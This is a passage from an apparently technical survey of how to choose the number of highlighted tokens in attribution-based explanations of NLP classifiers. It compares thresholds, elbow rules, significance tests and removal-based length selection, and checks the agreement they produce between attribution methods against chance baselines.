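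*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapted PECoRe to identify which retrieved documents a model used for its answer. For the step that finds context-dependent words in the answer, the paper compared the mean plus one standard deviation with a fixed threshold tuned on 142 annotated examples. The next table gives the average agreement, across five languages, with human judgements about which documents supported an answer.

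| Threshold for answer tokens | Top 3 context tokens | Top 5% of context tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 79.0% | 83.4% |
| Fixed value tuned on annotations | 84.8% | 86.7% |

The tuned fixed value did better in both columns. A fixed threshold can evidently work well when all the scores come from one model and one measure and there are annotations to tune it on. The per-example rule scores three to six percentage points lower but needs no annotations.

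Qi and colleagues also expected the length of an answer to matter, because their threshold depends on the mean and standard deviation of its scores. Citations were worse for short sentences in the answers. This is weak evidence against the threshold, though, because citations that the model wrote itself showed a similar trend, and the evaluation scores any sentence without a citation as zero.

### Medians and quantiles

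The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores, but used on its own as a threshold, it selects half of the tokens in every input, apart from ties and rounding. It is a special case of the quantile rule, which selects the tokens that score above a chosen percentile. For example, a threshold at the 90th percentile of an input's scores selects its top 10% of tokens. Using a quantile of a single input's scores as the threshold is therefore the same as setting k to a percentage of the input's length.

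Qi and colleagues found that selecting a percentage of the context tokens worked better than selecting a fixed number, as the table shows. On a second dataset with longer answers, replacing the top 3 with the top 5% raised the F1 score for citations from 41.9 to 45.6 for one model and from 25.1 to 27.6 for another. They take this as support for adaptive selection. But 5% of any context longer than 60 tokens is more than three tokens, so the improvement could also come from a larger k. The exact percentage mattered little, since agreement with annotators was similar from the top 3% to the top 20%. They compared the scores by document, so extra tokens from a document that the method had already cited would make no difference.

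If the threshold is a quantile calculated over many inputs, such as the 90th percentile of all scores in a dataset, k depends on how many of an input's scores exceed the threshold, and can be zero. This has the same problems as a fixed minimum score, because longer inputs with smaller scores tend to get fewer highlighted tokens.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of setting the threshold for highlighting tokens. To describe what a group of neurons does in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, their system highlights tokens with high attribution scores and gives the text to a language model, which writes the description. Another model then predicts the scores from the description alone, and the correlation between the predicted and actual scores measures how good the description is.

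Arora and colleagues tested two ways of setting the threshold. One used the k-th highest score in the whole dataset, and the other used the highest percentile from a list that still highlighted at least k different pieces of text. They tried k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with both, and the percentile rule with k = 1 gave the best descriptions. Because k is only a minimum in this rule, the result does not mean that one highlighted token per text is enough. The experiment measured how useful the highlights were to a language model, which may differ from how useful they are to people or how well they make attribution methods agree.

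### Negative scores

All of these thresholds depend on how negative scores are handled. Including them in the calculation lowers the mean, so more tokens score above it, and these can include tokens with negative scores. For "Great movie for a great nap!", Integrated Gradient × Input gives every token a negative score, with a mean of −.14. The mean rule selects both occurrences of "great" and the exclamation mark, so a user would see three tokens highlighted as reasons for the label, even though all three count against it.

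One remedy is to calculate the threshold from the positive scores only:

$$t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_i, \qquad P = \{\, i : a_i > 0 \,\}$$

For Integrated Gradient × Input, this selects nothing, which is a more honest result. Another remedy is to ignore the signs and compare magnitudes. The LIME scores for the same sentence show how much the choice can matter:

| Threshold | Selected tokens |
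|---|---|
| Mean of all scores (−.02) | nap, exclamation mark, for, a |
| Mean of positive scores (.09) | nap |
| Mean magnitude (.09) | second "great", nap |

Using the mean of all scores as the threshold selects "a", which has a score of −.01. Using magnitudes selects one word that counts against the label and one that counts for it, so the highlights would need two colours. Using only positive scores shows why the model chose this label but hides everything that counted against it, which someone denied a loan may also want to know.

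Restricting the mean to positive scores also creates a new instability, because a small change in a score near zero can move the threshold. In the invented example, A gives the full stop −.01. A's nine positive scores have a mean of .234, so "suit", with .22, falls below the threshold. If the full stop had scored .01, the mean would have been .212 and "suit" would have passed. With the neighbour condition, dropping "suit" reduces A's peaks to "man", "reading" and "paper", and agreement@k with B falls from .70 to .60.

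### Thresholds compared on e-SNLI

In 2024, Kamp and colleagues tested twelve thresholds on the six attribution methods: the mean, the mean plus or minus one or two standard deviations, and the median, each calculated once from all scores and once from positive scores only. They kept the neighbour condition throughout, so k counts only peaks. The table leaves out the thresholds below the mean, which removed few or no peaks, and the positive-score versions with standard deviations added.

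| Method | Mean | Mean + 1 SD | Mean + 2 SD | Median | Positive mean | Positive median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.54 | 2.16 | 1.25 | 6.19 | 3.34 | 5.01 |
| LIME | 5.34 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 7.13 | 3.56 | 5.59 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 4.58 | 2.41 | 1.39 | 6.20 | 4.58 | 6.20 |
| Gradient × Input | 6.83 | 2.39 | .68 | 7.08 | 3.51 | 4.69 |
| Integrated Gradient | 7.30 | 2.66 | .64 | 7.41 | 3.47 | 4.54 |
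| Integrated Gradient × Input | 5.68 | 2.27 | 1.02 | 6.83 | 3.83 | 5.38 |

Excluding negative scores changes k the most. Integrated Gradient then selects 3.47 tokens instead of 7.30, and Gradient × Input selects 3.51 instead of 6.83. Vanilla Gradient does not change because its scores are never negative. Integrated Gradient selects 60% more tokens than Partition SHAP when the threshold is the mean of all scores, but all six methods select between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens when it is the mean of the positive scores. Much of the difference in k between methods therefore came from how many negative scores they produce, not from how many words they treat as important.

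For Integrated Gradient, the mean and the median of all scores give almost the same k, as expected if its positive and negative scores roughly balance. Partition SHAP selects fewer tokens with the mean than with the median, which is consistent with a few very high scores raising the mean.

Using the median as a threshold removes few peaks, because a peak falls below the median only if both of its neighbours do too. If the scores were in random order, about one peak in eight would fall below the median. The threshold actually removed between 12% and 19% of the peaks, depending on the method.

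A threshold of two standard deviations is too strict for these inputs. Since k is a whole number, an average k of .64 means that Integrated Gradient selected no tokens for at least 36% of the inputs. If neither of two methods selects a token, agreement@k is zero divided by zero, so researchers would have to decide how to count such inputs.

Kamp and colleagues then looked for thresholds whose k came closest to the number of words that annotators marked, 4 ± 3. For each method, they calculated the distance

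$$d = \sqrt{(\bar k - 4)^2 + (s_k - 3)^2}$$

where $\bar k$ is the average k and $s_k$ its standard deviation across inputs. Averaged over the six methods, the distance was 1.5 for the positive mean, 1.7 for the positive median and 2.0 for the mean of all scores. (The paper gives 9.1, 10.3 and 12.3 and calls them averages, but they are sums over the six methods.) The next closest was the mean plus one standard deviation, at 2.5.

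The positive mean clearly does best by this measure, but third place depends on whether the spread of k is counted. On average k alone, the mean plus one standard deviation would rank third, missing the human average by 1.65 tokens, compared with 1.71 for the mean of all scores. The mean of all scores ranks third in the full comparison because its k varies more from input to input, as the number of marked words does.

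Matching the average and spread is also a weak test. A rule could select seven tokens whenever annotators marked one, and one whenever they marked seven, and still match both figures. Showing that a threshold finds the right k would require comparing the number of tokens it selects with the number annotators marked in each sentence. The distances are still a reasonable way to discard thresholds that are far too strict or too lenient. The positive mean also did better than the other two shortlisted thresholds in a separate test against shuffled scores.

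### A share of the total score

Another rule selects tokens from the top until they account for a chosen share $c$ of all the positive scores. If $a_{(1)}, a_{(2)}, \ldots$ are the scores in descending order,

$$k = \min\Big\{\, j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} a_{(i)} \ge c \sum_{i \in P} a_i \,\Big\}$$

This rule has an appealing interpretation for methods such as Integrated Gradient and SHAP, whose scores are shares of a change in the output. With $c = .8$, the selected tokens account for 80% of all contributions towards the label. This interpretation does not apply to Vanilla Gradient because it lacks completeness.

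In the invented example, an 80% threshold selects four tokens for A and six for B. A's top four scores add up to 1.75 out of 2.11, while B's scores are more even and its top five add up to only 1.15 out of 1.50. B's sixth token is the full stop, which a user may find strange, but the larger k correctly reflects that B spreads its scores over many tokens.

Many small scores can add up, which is a problem for long inputs. If A's sentence had 20 more tokens with a score of .02 each, the total would rise by .40, and reaching 80% would take six tokens instead of four. The additional two would be "suit" and "in", and "in" has a score of only .05. The 80% threshold is also as arbitrary as any fixed k, although it has the same meaning for every input.

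### Gaps and elbows

People who look at a sorted list of scores often cut it where the scores drop. The simplest version of this idea cuts at the largest difference between consecutive scores:

$$k = \arg\max_{j}\,\big(a_{(j)} - a_{(j+1)}\big)$$

For Partition SHAP's scores on "Great movie for a great nap!", this selects both occurrences of "great", which is the obvious answer. Vanilla Gradient's sorted scores are .23, .17, .14, .12, .06, .05 and .04, so the gaps after the first and fourth tokens tie for the largest. A change in the third decimal place could decide between k = 1 and k = 4.

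The k chosen by this rule can also jump when the gaps are large. In the invented example, A's largest gap is .17, after the fifth token, and its gap after the first token is .15. If "reading", the most important word, had scored .63 instead of .60, k would have dropped from five to one.

Elbow rules use the shape of the whole curve instead of a single gap. One common version draws a straight line, or chord, from the highest score to the lowest and finds the point on the curve furthest from it. *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (Lüdtke, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt, 2023) uses the elbow idea to decide how many features explain why a data point is unusual, based on a drop in the data point's probability as the number of features grows. In two examples from a breast cancer dataset, the drop came at the known correct sizes of four and two features. This curve comes from the model's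 own probabilities, which may have clearer elbows than sorted attribution scores.

An elbow detector that measures distance from the chord, the straight line between a curve's ends, has to measure on the side where the curve lies. Boya, Bandaru and colleagues report in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (October 2026) that their first detector measured the distance above the chord, which suits a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Their own curve dropped steeply and then flattened, so it lay below the chord everywhere except at its ends, and the detector could only pick an end. It returned 1 or 64 on all 15 smooth artificial curves of this shape with 64 points, and 1, 2, 63 or 64 on all 260 noisy ones. Measuring below the chord gave the correct answer on all 180 noisy test curves with a known elbow.

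Sorted attribution scores often have the same shape, although Boya and colleagues were not working with attribution scores. Qi and colleagues, for example, show a case where a few context tokens have high scores and most of the rest have low ones. A's profile in the invented example also has this shape. All its intermediate points lie below the chord, so the faulty detector would select one token or all ten. Measuring distance below the chord puts the elbow at the sixth token, "in". B's curve is bumpier and crosses the chord. The faulty detector would give k = 3 for B, which is plausible enough that the mistake would be easy to miss.

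Even with the correct side, the elbow can be counted or left out. Boya and colleagues count it, which gives six tokens for A. But the sixth token, "in", scores .05, down from .22 for "suit", and is the first token of the flat part. Stopping at five therefore seems more sensible for highlighting words.

### The rules applied to one sentence

The next table applies the rules to the sentence about the man reading a paper, without the neighbour condition.

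| Rule | k for A | k for B | Agreement@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above .1 | 5 | 5 | .83 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | .83 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 2 | 3 | .50 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Median | 5 | 5 | .83 |
| Mean of positive scores | 4 | 5 | .75 |
| Median of positive scores | 4 | 5 | .75 |
| Top 20% of tokens | 2 | 2 | .50 |
| 80% of positive total | 4 | 6 | .71 |
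| Largest gap | 5 | 5 | .83 |
| Elbow below the chord, elbow included | 6 | 6 | .86 |

Four quite different rules select the top five tokens from each method, because both profiles have their largest gap after the fifth token. When a profile has such a gap, the choice between reasonable rules may not matter much. The stricter rules give no overlap, because A and B have different top tokens. A researcher could therefore publish an agreement anywhere from .50 to .86 for these two profiles with a rule that sounds reasonable. We can't use agreement to decide which rule is best, because more lenient rules usually produce higher agreement.

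### Scores that vary between runs

LIME and sampling-based versions of SHAP give slightly different scores each time, because they estimate them from random samples. A significance test can show whether the difference between the last selected token and the first excluded one is larger than this noise. In its simplest form, with estimated scores $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$ and standard errors $s_i$ and $s_j$,

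$$z = \frac{\hat a_i - \hat a_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}$$

and the cut is reliable at the 5% level if $z$ exceeds 1.96. Suppose that every score in the invented example has a standard error of .02. Two scores must then differ by at least .055. For B, the only cut that passes is the one after the fifth token. For A, cuts after the first, third, fourth and fifth tokens all pass.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) develops more careful tests, which limit the probability of any mistake in the part of a ranking they identify as stable, and applies them to SHAP and LIME. For Shapley-based rankings, at most the top six features were stable, and a substantial fraction of inputs had one stable rank or none. At the 5% level, the tests could not confirm the top feature for over 25% of the inputs. For those inputs, a disagreement with another method about the most important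 feature might disappear if someone ran the same method again.

The top of the ranking is sometimes more stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies how grouping numerical features into ranges affects SHAP and LIME scores. With five or more ranges, LIME's scores changed no more than they do between two runs on the same data. With three ranges of one type, SHAP's scores typically shifted by about 5% of the total, which is enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, but the top never changed. A threshold often falls in the middle of the ranking, so the tokens just above and below it may be the least reliable part of an explanation.

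Significance does not show which tokens are important, though. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared 120 pairs of explanations and found nearly all the differences it tested significant, including small ones, so it calls significance "cheap". Similarly, taking more samples lets more values of k pass the test. In the invented example, four times as many samples would halve the standard errors, and cuts after B's first, third, fifth, eighth and ninth tokens would then all be reliable. Vanilla Gradient involves no sampling, so any difference between two of its scores would pass. It is therefore better to choose k by another rule and use a significance test to check it. If the cut fails the test, researchers can take more samples or move the cut to the nearest gap that passes.

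## Choosing k by removing tokens and rerunning the model

Peak detection and thresholds set k from the attribution scores alone. Another approach is to hide the highest-scoring tokens, rerun the model and measure how much its output changes. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) uses this to choose a separate k for each input. It aims to make explanations more faithful, not to make attribution methods agree.

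### The length with the largest effect

The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the tokens with one attribution method and rank them.
2. Mask the top token and run the model. Then mask the top two, the top three and so on, up to a limit of N tokens.
3. Each time, measure how far the probabilities of the labels have moved from their values for the full text.
4. Keep the number of tokens that produced the largest change.

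If $M(x)$ is the model's output for the full text and $R_j$ is the top-j set, then

$$k = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le N} \Delta\big(M(x),\, M(x \setminus R_j)\big)$$

For $\Delta$, Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $\mu$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{\mu(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

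The fall in the predicted label's probability worked about as well as the divergence, which doesn't show whether that probability rose or fell. If a model with two labels starts at .60, a rise to .95 gives a divergence of .10, while a fall to .30 gives only .05. Masking words that counted against the label can therefore produce a large divergence.

The same procedure can mask the highest-scoring run of adjacent tokens instead of the top tokens regardless of position. This would keep a phrase like "not good" together, which peak detection cannot do.

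Testing each length takes one forward pass of the model, so a limit of N tokens takes N passes for each attribution method. On abstracts of medical trials, which average 363 words, a limit of 10% means about 36 passes. Chrysostomou and Aletras cut this to five by testing lengths only at every 2% of the text. The average time per abstract fell from 1.99 to 0.26 seconds, with little loss on tests of faithfulness. This saves no time on short texts, because 2% of an 18-word sentence is less than one word.

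### An invented example

Suppose that the classifier has two labels and gives its chosen label a probability of .90 for "The man in a suit is reading a paper." With N = 5, masking the top tokens of methods A and B gives these invented probabilities:

| Tokens masked | Using A's ranking | Using B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .90 | .90 |
| 1 | .55 | .80 |
| 2 | .25 | .72 |
| 3 | .28 | .74 |
| 4 | .30 | .73 |
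| 5 | .27 | .41 |

The rule selects two tokens for A, "reading" and "paper". It selects five for B, because the probability drops sharply only once "reading", B's fifth token, is masked. B's k is larger because B ranked an important word too low, not because five words mattered.

The two sets contain six distinct tokens in total and share one, so agreement@k is .58, compared with .83 at a fixed k of 5. Choosing k for faithfulness can therefore lower agreement.

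Stopping early is also risky. In the example, someone who stopped when removing the third token made no further difference would never reach "reading" in B's ranking. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried stopping early and found that it worked poorly on long texts, because the search ended before capturing all the necessary information.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* introduced two measures of faithfulness that also rely on removing tokens. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the label's probability when the selected tokens are removed. *Sufficiency* is the fall when only the selected tokens remain. Let $p(x)$ be the probability for the full text, $p(x \setminus R)$ the probability without the selected tokens and $p(R)$ the probability with nothing else:

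$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Chrysostomou and Aletras reverse the second measure so that higher is better, and scale both by the fall from the full text to a blank input, $p(0)$. As long as the probabilities for the partial texts lie between those for the blank input and the full text, their versions simplify to

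$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus R)}{p(x) - p(0)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(R) - p(0)}{p(x) - p(0)}$$

Suppose the label in the example has a probability of .20 for a blank input and .76 for an input of only "reading" and "paper". A's selection then has a comprehensiveness of .65/.70, or .93, and a sufficiency of .56/.70, or .80.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive label, "great" alone is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the model can still use "superb" when "great" is removed.

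### Results on four datasets

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested on film-review sentences (SST), news articles (AG News), questions about a passage (MultiRC) and the medical abstracts (Evidence Inference). They used BERT or a related model for each dataset, and six scoring methods: attention weights, attention weights multiplied by their gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. The limit N was 10% of the text for the medical abstracts and 20% for the other datasets. The baseline always selected N tokens.

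The average selected length was 15% or 16% of the text when the limit was 20%, and 7% or 8% when it was 10%. Selections were about 15 tokens shorter than the limit for the long MultiRC passages, but only about one token shorter for SST and AG News.

Each dataset provides 12 comparisons, from six scoring methods and two ways of selecting tokens (separately or as one run). Comprehensiveness improved in 25 of the 48 comparisons, including all 12 for MultiRC and nine for Evidence Inference, but none for SST, where it got worse in several. This decline is odd because the full length N should be among the candidates, so the selected length should do at least as well. It might occur because the divergence doesn't distinguish the direction of a change, or because lengths are rounded in short sentences. Sufficiency was lower in 42 of the 48 comparisons, usually by 10% to 20%.

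The same search can choose the scoring method for each input by keeping whichever method's tokens change the output most. The next table compares these choices with the best single method at a fixed length, for tokens selected separately. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Chosen for each input | SST | AG News | MultiRC | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .54 / .68 | .28 / .37 | .42 / .12 | .80 / .43 |
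| Length | .52 / .61 | .27 / .30 | .46 / .11 | .82 / .37 |
| Method | .57 / .63 | .41 / .44 | .59 / .09 | .84 / .38 |
| Length and method | .55 / .59 | .39 / .38 | .62 / .07 | .86 / .36 |

Choosing the method improves comprehensiveness much more than choosing the length does (.17 versus .04 on MultiRC). Choosing the method also avoids disagreement between explanations, since the user sees one per input instead of six.

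A shorter selection can still be easier to interpret. For one abstract, the model wrongly predicted that a treatment had significantly increased a bone-healing score at 12 months. The fixed-length selection included the statement that there was no difference at 12 months, which the model had evidently not used. The shorter selection stopped at the words "significantly better", from a sentence about earlier results, which made the mistake easier to understand. Both selections got perfect scores on both measures, so the scores did not reflect this advantage.

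### The limit still decides most of the length

Someone still has to choose N. Chrysostomou and Aletras took their limits from earlier work so that they could compare their lengths with fixed ones, and then repeated the experiment with N doubled. The selected tokens were still shorter than the new limit and more comprehensive than fixed-length selections, which they see as evidence that the method scales. The average lengths suggest a less favourable reading:

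| Dataset | Selected length with original N | Selected length with N doubled |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 16.1% of 20% | 30.0% of 40% |
| AG News | 15.8% of 20% | 33.2% of 40% |
| MultiRC | 15.0% of 20% | 29.3% of 40% |
| Evidence Inference | 7.5% of 10% | 14.7% of 20% |

Doubling the limit, N, roughly doubled the selected length, which stayed between 73% and 83% of N throughout. If the rule had found how many tokens mattered, the length should have changed little. The length may still vary sensibly between inputs, but its average depends mostly on N, which the researchers chose. One reason is that the rule doesn't penalize length, so it will add ten tokens for a tiny extra change in the output.

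A low limit can be just as harmful. For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull.", a fixed length of 20% allowed only "incredibly", whereas with a limit of 40% the method selected "incredibly dull".

Later users of the method also had to choose limits. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied it to human rights cases averaging 4,300 tokens. They set N to 2.5% of the text, or about 108 tokens in an average case, and added a minimum of five tokens because a single token is unlikely to be a meaningful legal reason. They also let the method select several passages per case. Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, includes the 2022 experiments and still describes finding the right length as an open problem.

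### Selecting and judging with the same measure

The selection rule selects for the largest change after removing tokens, and comprehensiveness also measures such a change. When $\Delta$ is the fall in the label's probability, the two quantities are the same before scaling. Better comprehensiveness therefore mostly shows that the search worked.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared LIME with a search that tried random sets of tokens and kept the one with the best score. With the same computing budget, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If someone chose the tokens by trying many sets and keeping the highest scorer, a high score is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method found the right tokens.

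Chrysostomou and Aletras can reply that they never optimised sufficiency. This strengthens their case for choosing the scoring method, which gave significantly better sufficiency than a single method in 18 of 24 comparisons, but not their case for choosing the length, where sufficiency usually fell. Some of that fall is unavoidable because fewer tokens usually carry less information. A fairer comparison would therefore use fixed-length selections with the same average length.

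Another good test compares the selected tokens with random sets of the same size. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens. It examines which parts of a model's earlier reasoning must be erased before the model will follow new evidence. For each input, it selects the top-ranked tokens that together hold 80% of the total score.

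One ranking scored each reasoning token by how much masking the answer changed that token's likelihood. Erasing the tokens it selected worked no better than erasing random ones. A second ranking scored tokens by their direct effect on the answer when left out one at a time. Erasing its selections worked better than erasing random sets and raised accuracy to 65%, compared with 46% when the researchers erased only the answer and 99% when they erased the whole path that led to it. Erasing tokens with 80% of the score therefore achieved much less than 80% of the possible improvement, probably because the effects of removing single tokens don't add up.

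### Inputs unlike the training data

When a model trained on complete sentences is given a masked one, its output may change because important words are missing or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but its response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

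They illustrate this with a model trained to classify single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in the classification training. The model's output for that token is largely arbitrary, yet it affects every word's importance score.

The way tokens are removed affects how much accuracy falls. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the drops in accuracy. Using BERT's own mask token, or hiding tokens from the attention mechanism, usually reduced accuracy least. On film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Chrysostomou and Aletras use a zeroed-out text as the blank input when they scale their scores, so their scores may partly depend on that choice.

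Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked texts as well as complete ones, by adding a copy of each training input with between 50% and 95% of its tokens masked at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised it by up to 22.9 points on masked ones. LIME's score for comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, fell by 7 to 16 points on the five main datasets, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated it.

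The length rule could be especially vulnerable to this problem. Each mask makes the text less familiar to the model, so the output may keep changing even after all the important words are masked. That would push k towards N, as in the experiments with doubled limits. Nobody seems to have tested this by applying the rule to a model trained on masked texts.

Diffusion language models may avoid much of the difficulty because they learn from masked text throughout training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients in such a model, on the grounds that the model has learned to treat it as missing information.

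### Small sets that are enough

Instead of looking for tokens whose removal changes the prediction, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve it. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set $S$ for which

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $x_S$ is the input with everything outside $S$ masked, and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. The threshold applies to the model's output, unlike thresholds on attribution scores. It is still a choice, but "keep the probability above .7" is easier to justify than "select at most 20% of the words".

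Checking every subset would take too long, so Carter and colleagues mask tokens one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least. When everything is masked, they restore tokens in reverse order until the output reaches $\tau$. They then mask the resulting set and search the remaining tokens for another, until the remaining tokens can no longer bring the output to $\tau$. Within each search, they keep masking after the output first falls below $\tau$, because it can recover. For one image of a handwritten 9, the full search found a smaller and clearer set of pixels after such a recovery.

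This search accounts for combinations of tokens better than a fixed ranking does, but finding one subset of $n$ tokens takes about $n(n+1)/2$ runs of the model. That is 231 runs for a 21-token sentence and about 66,000 for a 363-word abstract.

A cheaper version starts from an ordinary attribution ranking and adds tokens from the top until the output reaches $\tau$, which gives a dynamic k for any method. Carter and colleagues tried this on beer reviews with a network that predicts ratings for aroma. The lengths are percentages of the review:

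| How tokens were ranked | Median length | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues' search | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Effect of masking each token alone | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated Gradient | 7.7% | 89.7% |

LIME and Integrated Gradient usually needed only a small part of the review, but in the worst cases they needed most of it. A large k can be a sign of a poor ranking, as with method B in the invented example. A user could treat a large k as a warning, whereas a fixed k would hide the problem.

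Masked inputs are also a problem for sufficient subsets, perhaps a bigger one, because most of the text is missing. Carter and colleagues replace each missing word with the average of all word embeddings, which disturbed predictions less than zeros, padding or deletion. But Hase and colleagues found that an ordinary BERT model for sentence pairs was slightly more confident on the best subsets than on the full text. After the model was trained on masked texts, its confidence was 14 points lower on the best subsets than on the full text. Some subsets may therefore look sufficient because the model behaves oddly on incomplete text.

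### Effects on agreement between methods

Chrysostomou and Aletras do not report how much the methods agree at the lengths they select. Carter and colleagues compare the lengths and quality of the selected sets, but not how much the sets from LIME and Integrated Gradients overlap. No later study seems to have measured this either.

Choosing k this way could raise or lower the measured agreement between methods. Carter and colleagues show a beer review with three separate subsets of tokens, each enough on its own for the model to predict a high aroma rating. Two methods could each select a different subset and share no tokens, even though both subsets are sufficient.

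In the review with "great" and "superb", suppose one method ranks "great" first and "superb" second, and the other ranks them in reverse. Choosing k by looking for a sufficient subset selects one word for each method, and the methods disagree completely. The prediction falls only when both words are missing, so choosing k by the largest change after removal selects both words for each method, and the methods agree completely.

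The result could be the opposite for "The film is not good." Suppose the model needs both "not" and "good" to predict a negative label, and masking either word alone changes its output more than masking both. The removal rule then selects only each method's top word, "good" for one and "not" for the other, while the search for a sufficient subset selects both words for both methods.

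## Whether dynamic k raises agreement beyond chance

Peak detection selects an average of 7.3 tokens for Integrated Gradient and 6.8 for Gradient × Input when the threshold is the mean of all scores. These two methods also gained the most agreement when Kamp and colleagues replaced a fixed k with a dynamic one. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so the gains might come entirely from set size rather than better-chosen tokens.

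In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, Kuncheva compared ten random orderings of the same features. The Jaccard overlap between the first k features of each ordering grew with k, although the orderings were unrelated. Kuncheva argues that a measure of consistency should be high only when the overlap exceeds what chance would produce.

### An estimate from the published averages

The sentences in the 2024 paper by Kamp and colleagues have an average of 24.4 tokens. Two methods that pick $k_A$ and $k_B$ of $n$ tokens at random share $I = k_A k_B / n$ tokens on average, which gives roughly

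$$\text{chance agreement@}k \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{I}{k_A + k_B - I}\right)$$

| Pair of methods | Tokens selected | Expected shared tokens | Chance agreement@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, fixed k of 4 | 4 and 4 | .66 | .54 |
| Integrated Gradient and Partition SHAP, dynamic k | 7.3 and 4.5 | 1.36 | .56 |
| Integrated Gradient and LIME, dynamic k | 7.3 and 5.3 | 1.60 | .57 |
| Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input, dynamic k | 7.3 and 6.8 | 2.04 | .58 |

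Chance agreement therefore rises by .02 to .04 when dynamic k replaces a fixed k of 4. Kamp and colleagues report gains of .00 to .02 for pairs involving these two methods. On these figures, dynamic k raised agreement no more than adding random tokens would have, and for some pairs slightly less.

This calculation uses published averages and treats every sentence as an average one. Averaging over all possible overlaps, instead of using the average overlap, adds about .01 to each figure but hardly changes the differences between them.

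A comparison in the 2024 paper looks more favourable. Kamp and colleagues report an average agreement@k of .61 across all pairs of methods, against a random baseline of .54. To get the baseline, they shuffled two lists of 100 zeros and ones a thousand times. Each list had 16 ones because four tokens are 16% of an average sentence.

But the .61 comes from dynamic k, which selects an average of 5.7 tokens across the six methods, or 23% of the sentence. Lists with 23 ones have a baseline of .57, which Kamp and colleagues calculated for another purpose. With that baseline, the margin over chance is .04 instead of .07.

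### Shuffled copies of each profile

Later in the same paper, Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that a large k can inflate agreement, and they use a better test. The *shuffled baseline* works as follows:

1. Take one method's attribution profile for a sentence and put the scores in random order.
2. Select tokens from the original profile and from the shuffled copy with the same peak rule.
3. Calculate agreement@k between the two selections and average it over the dataset.
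4. Compare the result with the method's agreement with each of the other five methods.

Shuffling a method's scores across tokens preserves the scores and their mean but removes the information about which tokens are important. If a method agrees less with another method than with its own shuffled scores, the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that they identified the same important tokens.

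For the invented sentence about the man reading a paper, a shuffle might assign method A's scores to the ten tokens in the order .40, .05, .22, −.01, .45, .30, .02, .03, .60, .04. The peaks above the mean are then "in", "suit" and "paper". A's real peaks are "man", "suit", "reading" and "paper", so the two selections share two of five distinct tokens, and agreement@k is .70. A and B have the same agreement with dynamic k. One lucky shuffle is weak evidence, but it shows that a short sentence can easily produce a respectable score by chance, which is why the baseline has to be an average over many sentences.

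The next table gives the results on tokens for two thresholds. The figures for the mean of positive scores come from the paper's appendix. Each range runs from a method's lowest agreement with another method to its highest.

| Method | Baseline, mean of all scores | Agreement with other methods | Baseline, mean of positive scores | Agreement with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | .56 | .56–.78 | .55 | .55–.81 |
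| LIME | .57 | .57–.78 | .55 | .55–.81 |
| Vanilla Gradient | .56 | .58–.68 | .56 | .58–.68 |
| Gradient × Input | .59 | .56–.60 | .55 | .55–.58 |
| Integrated Gradient | .60 | .58–.59 | .55 | .55–.58 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | .58 | .58–.64 | .55 | .57–.65 |

With the mean of all scores, the two methods that fail are Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input, which dynamic k was supposed to help. Integrated Gradient agrees less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores. Gradient × Input's lowest agreement is .56, with Partition SHAP, and its highest is only .01 above its baseline of .59.

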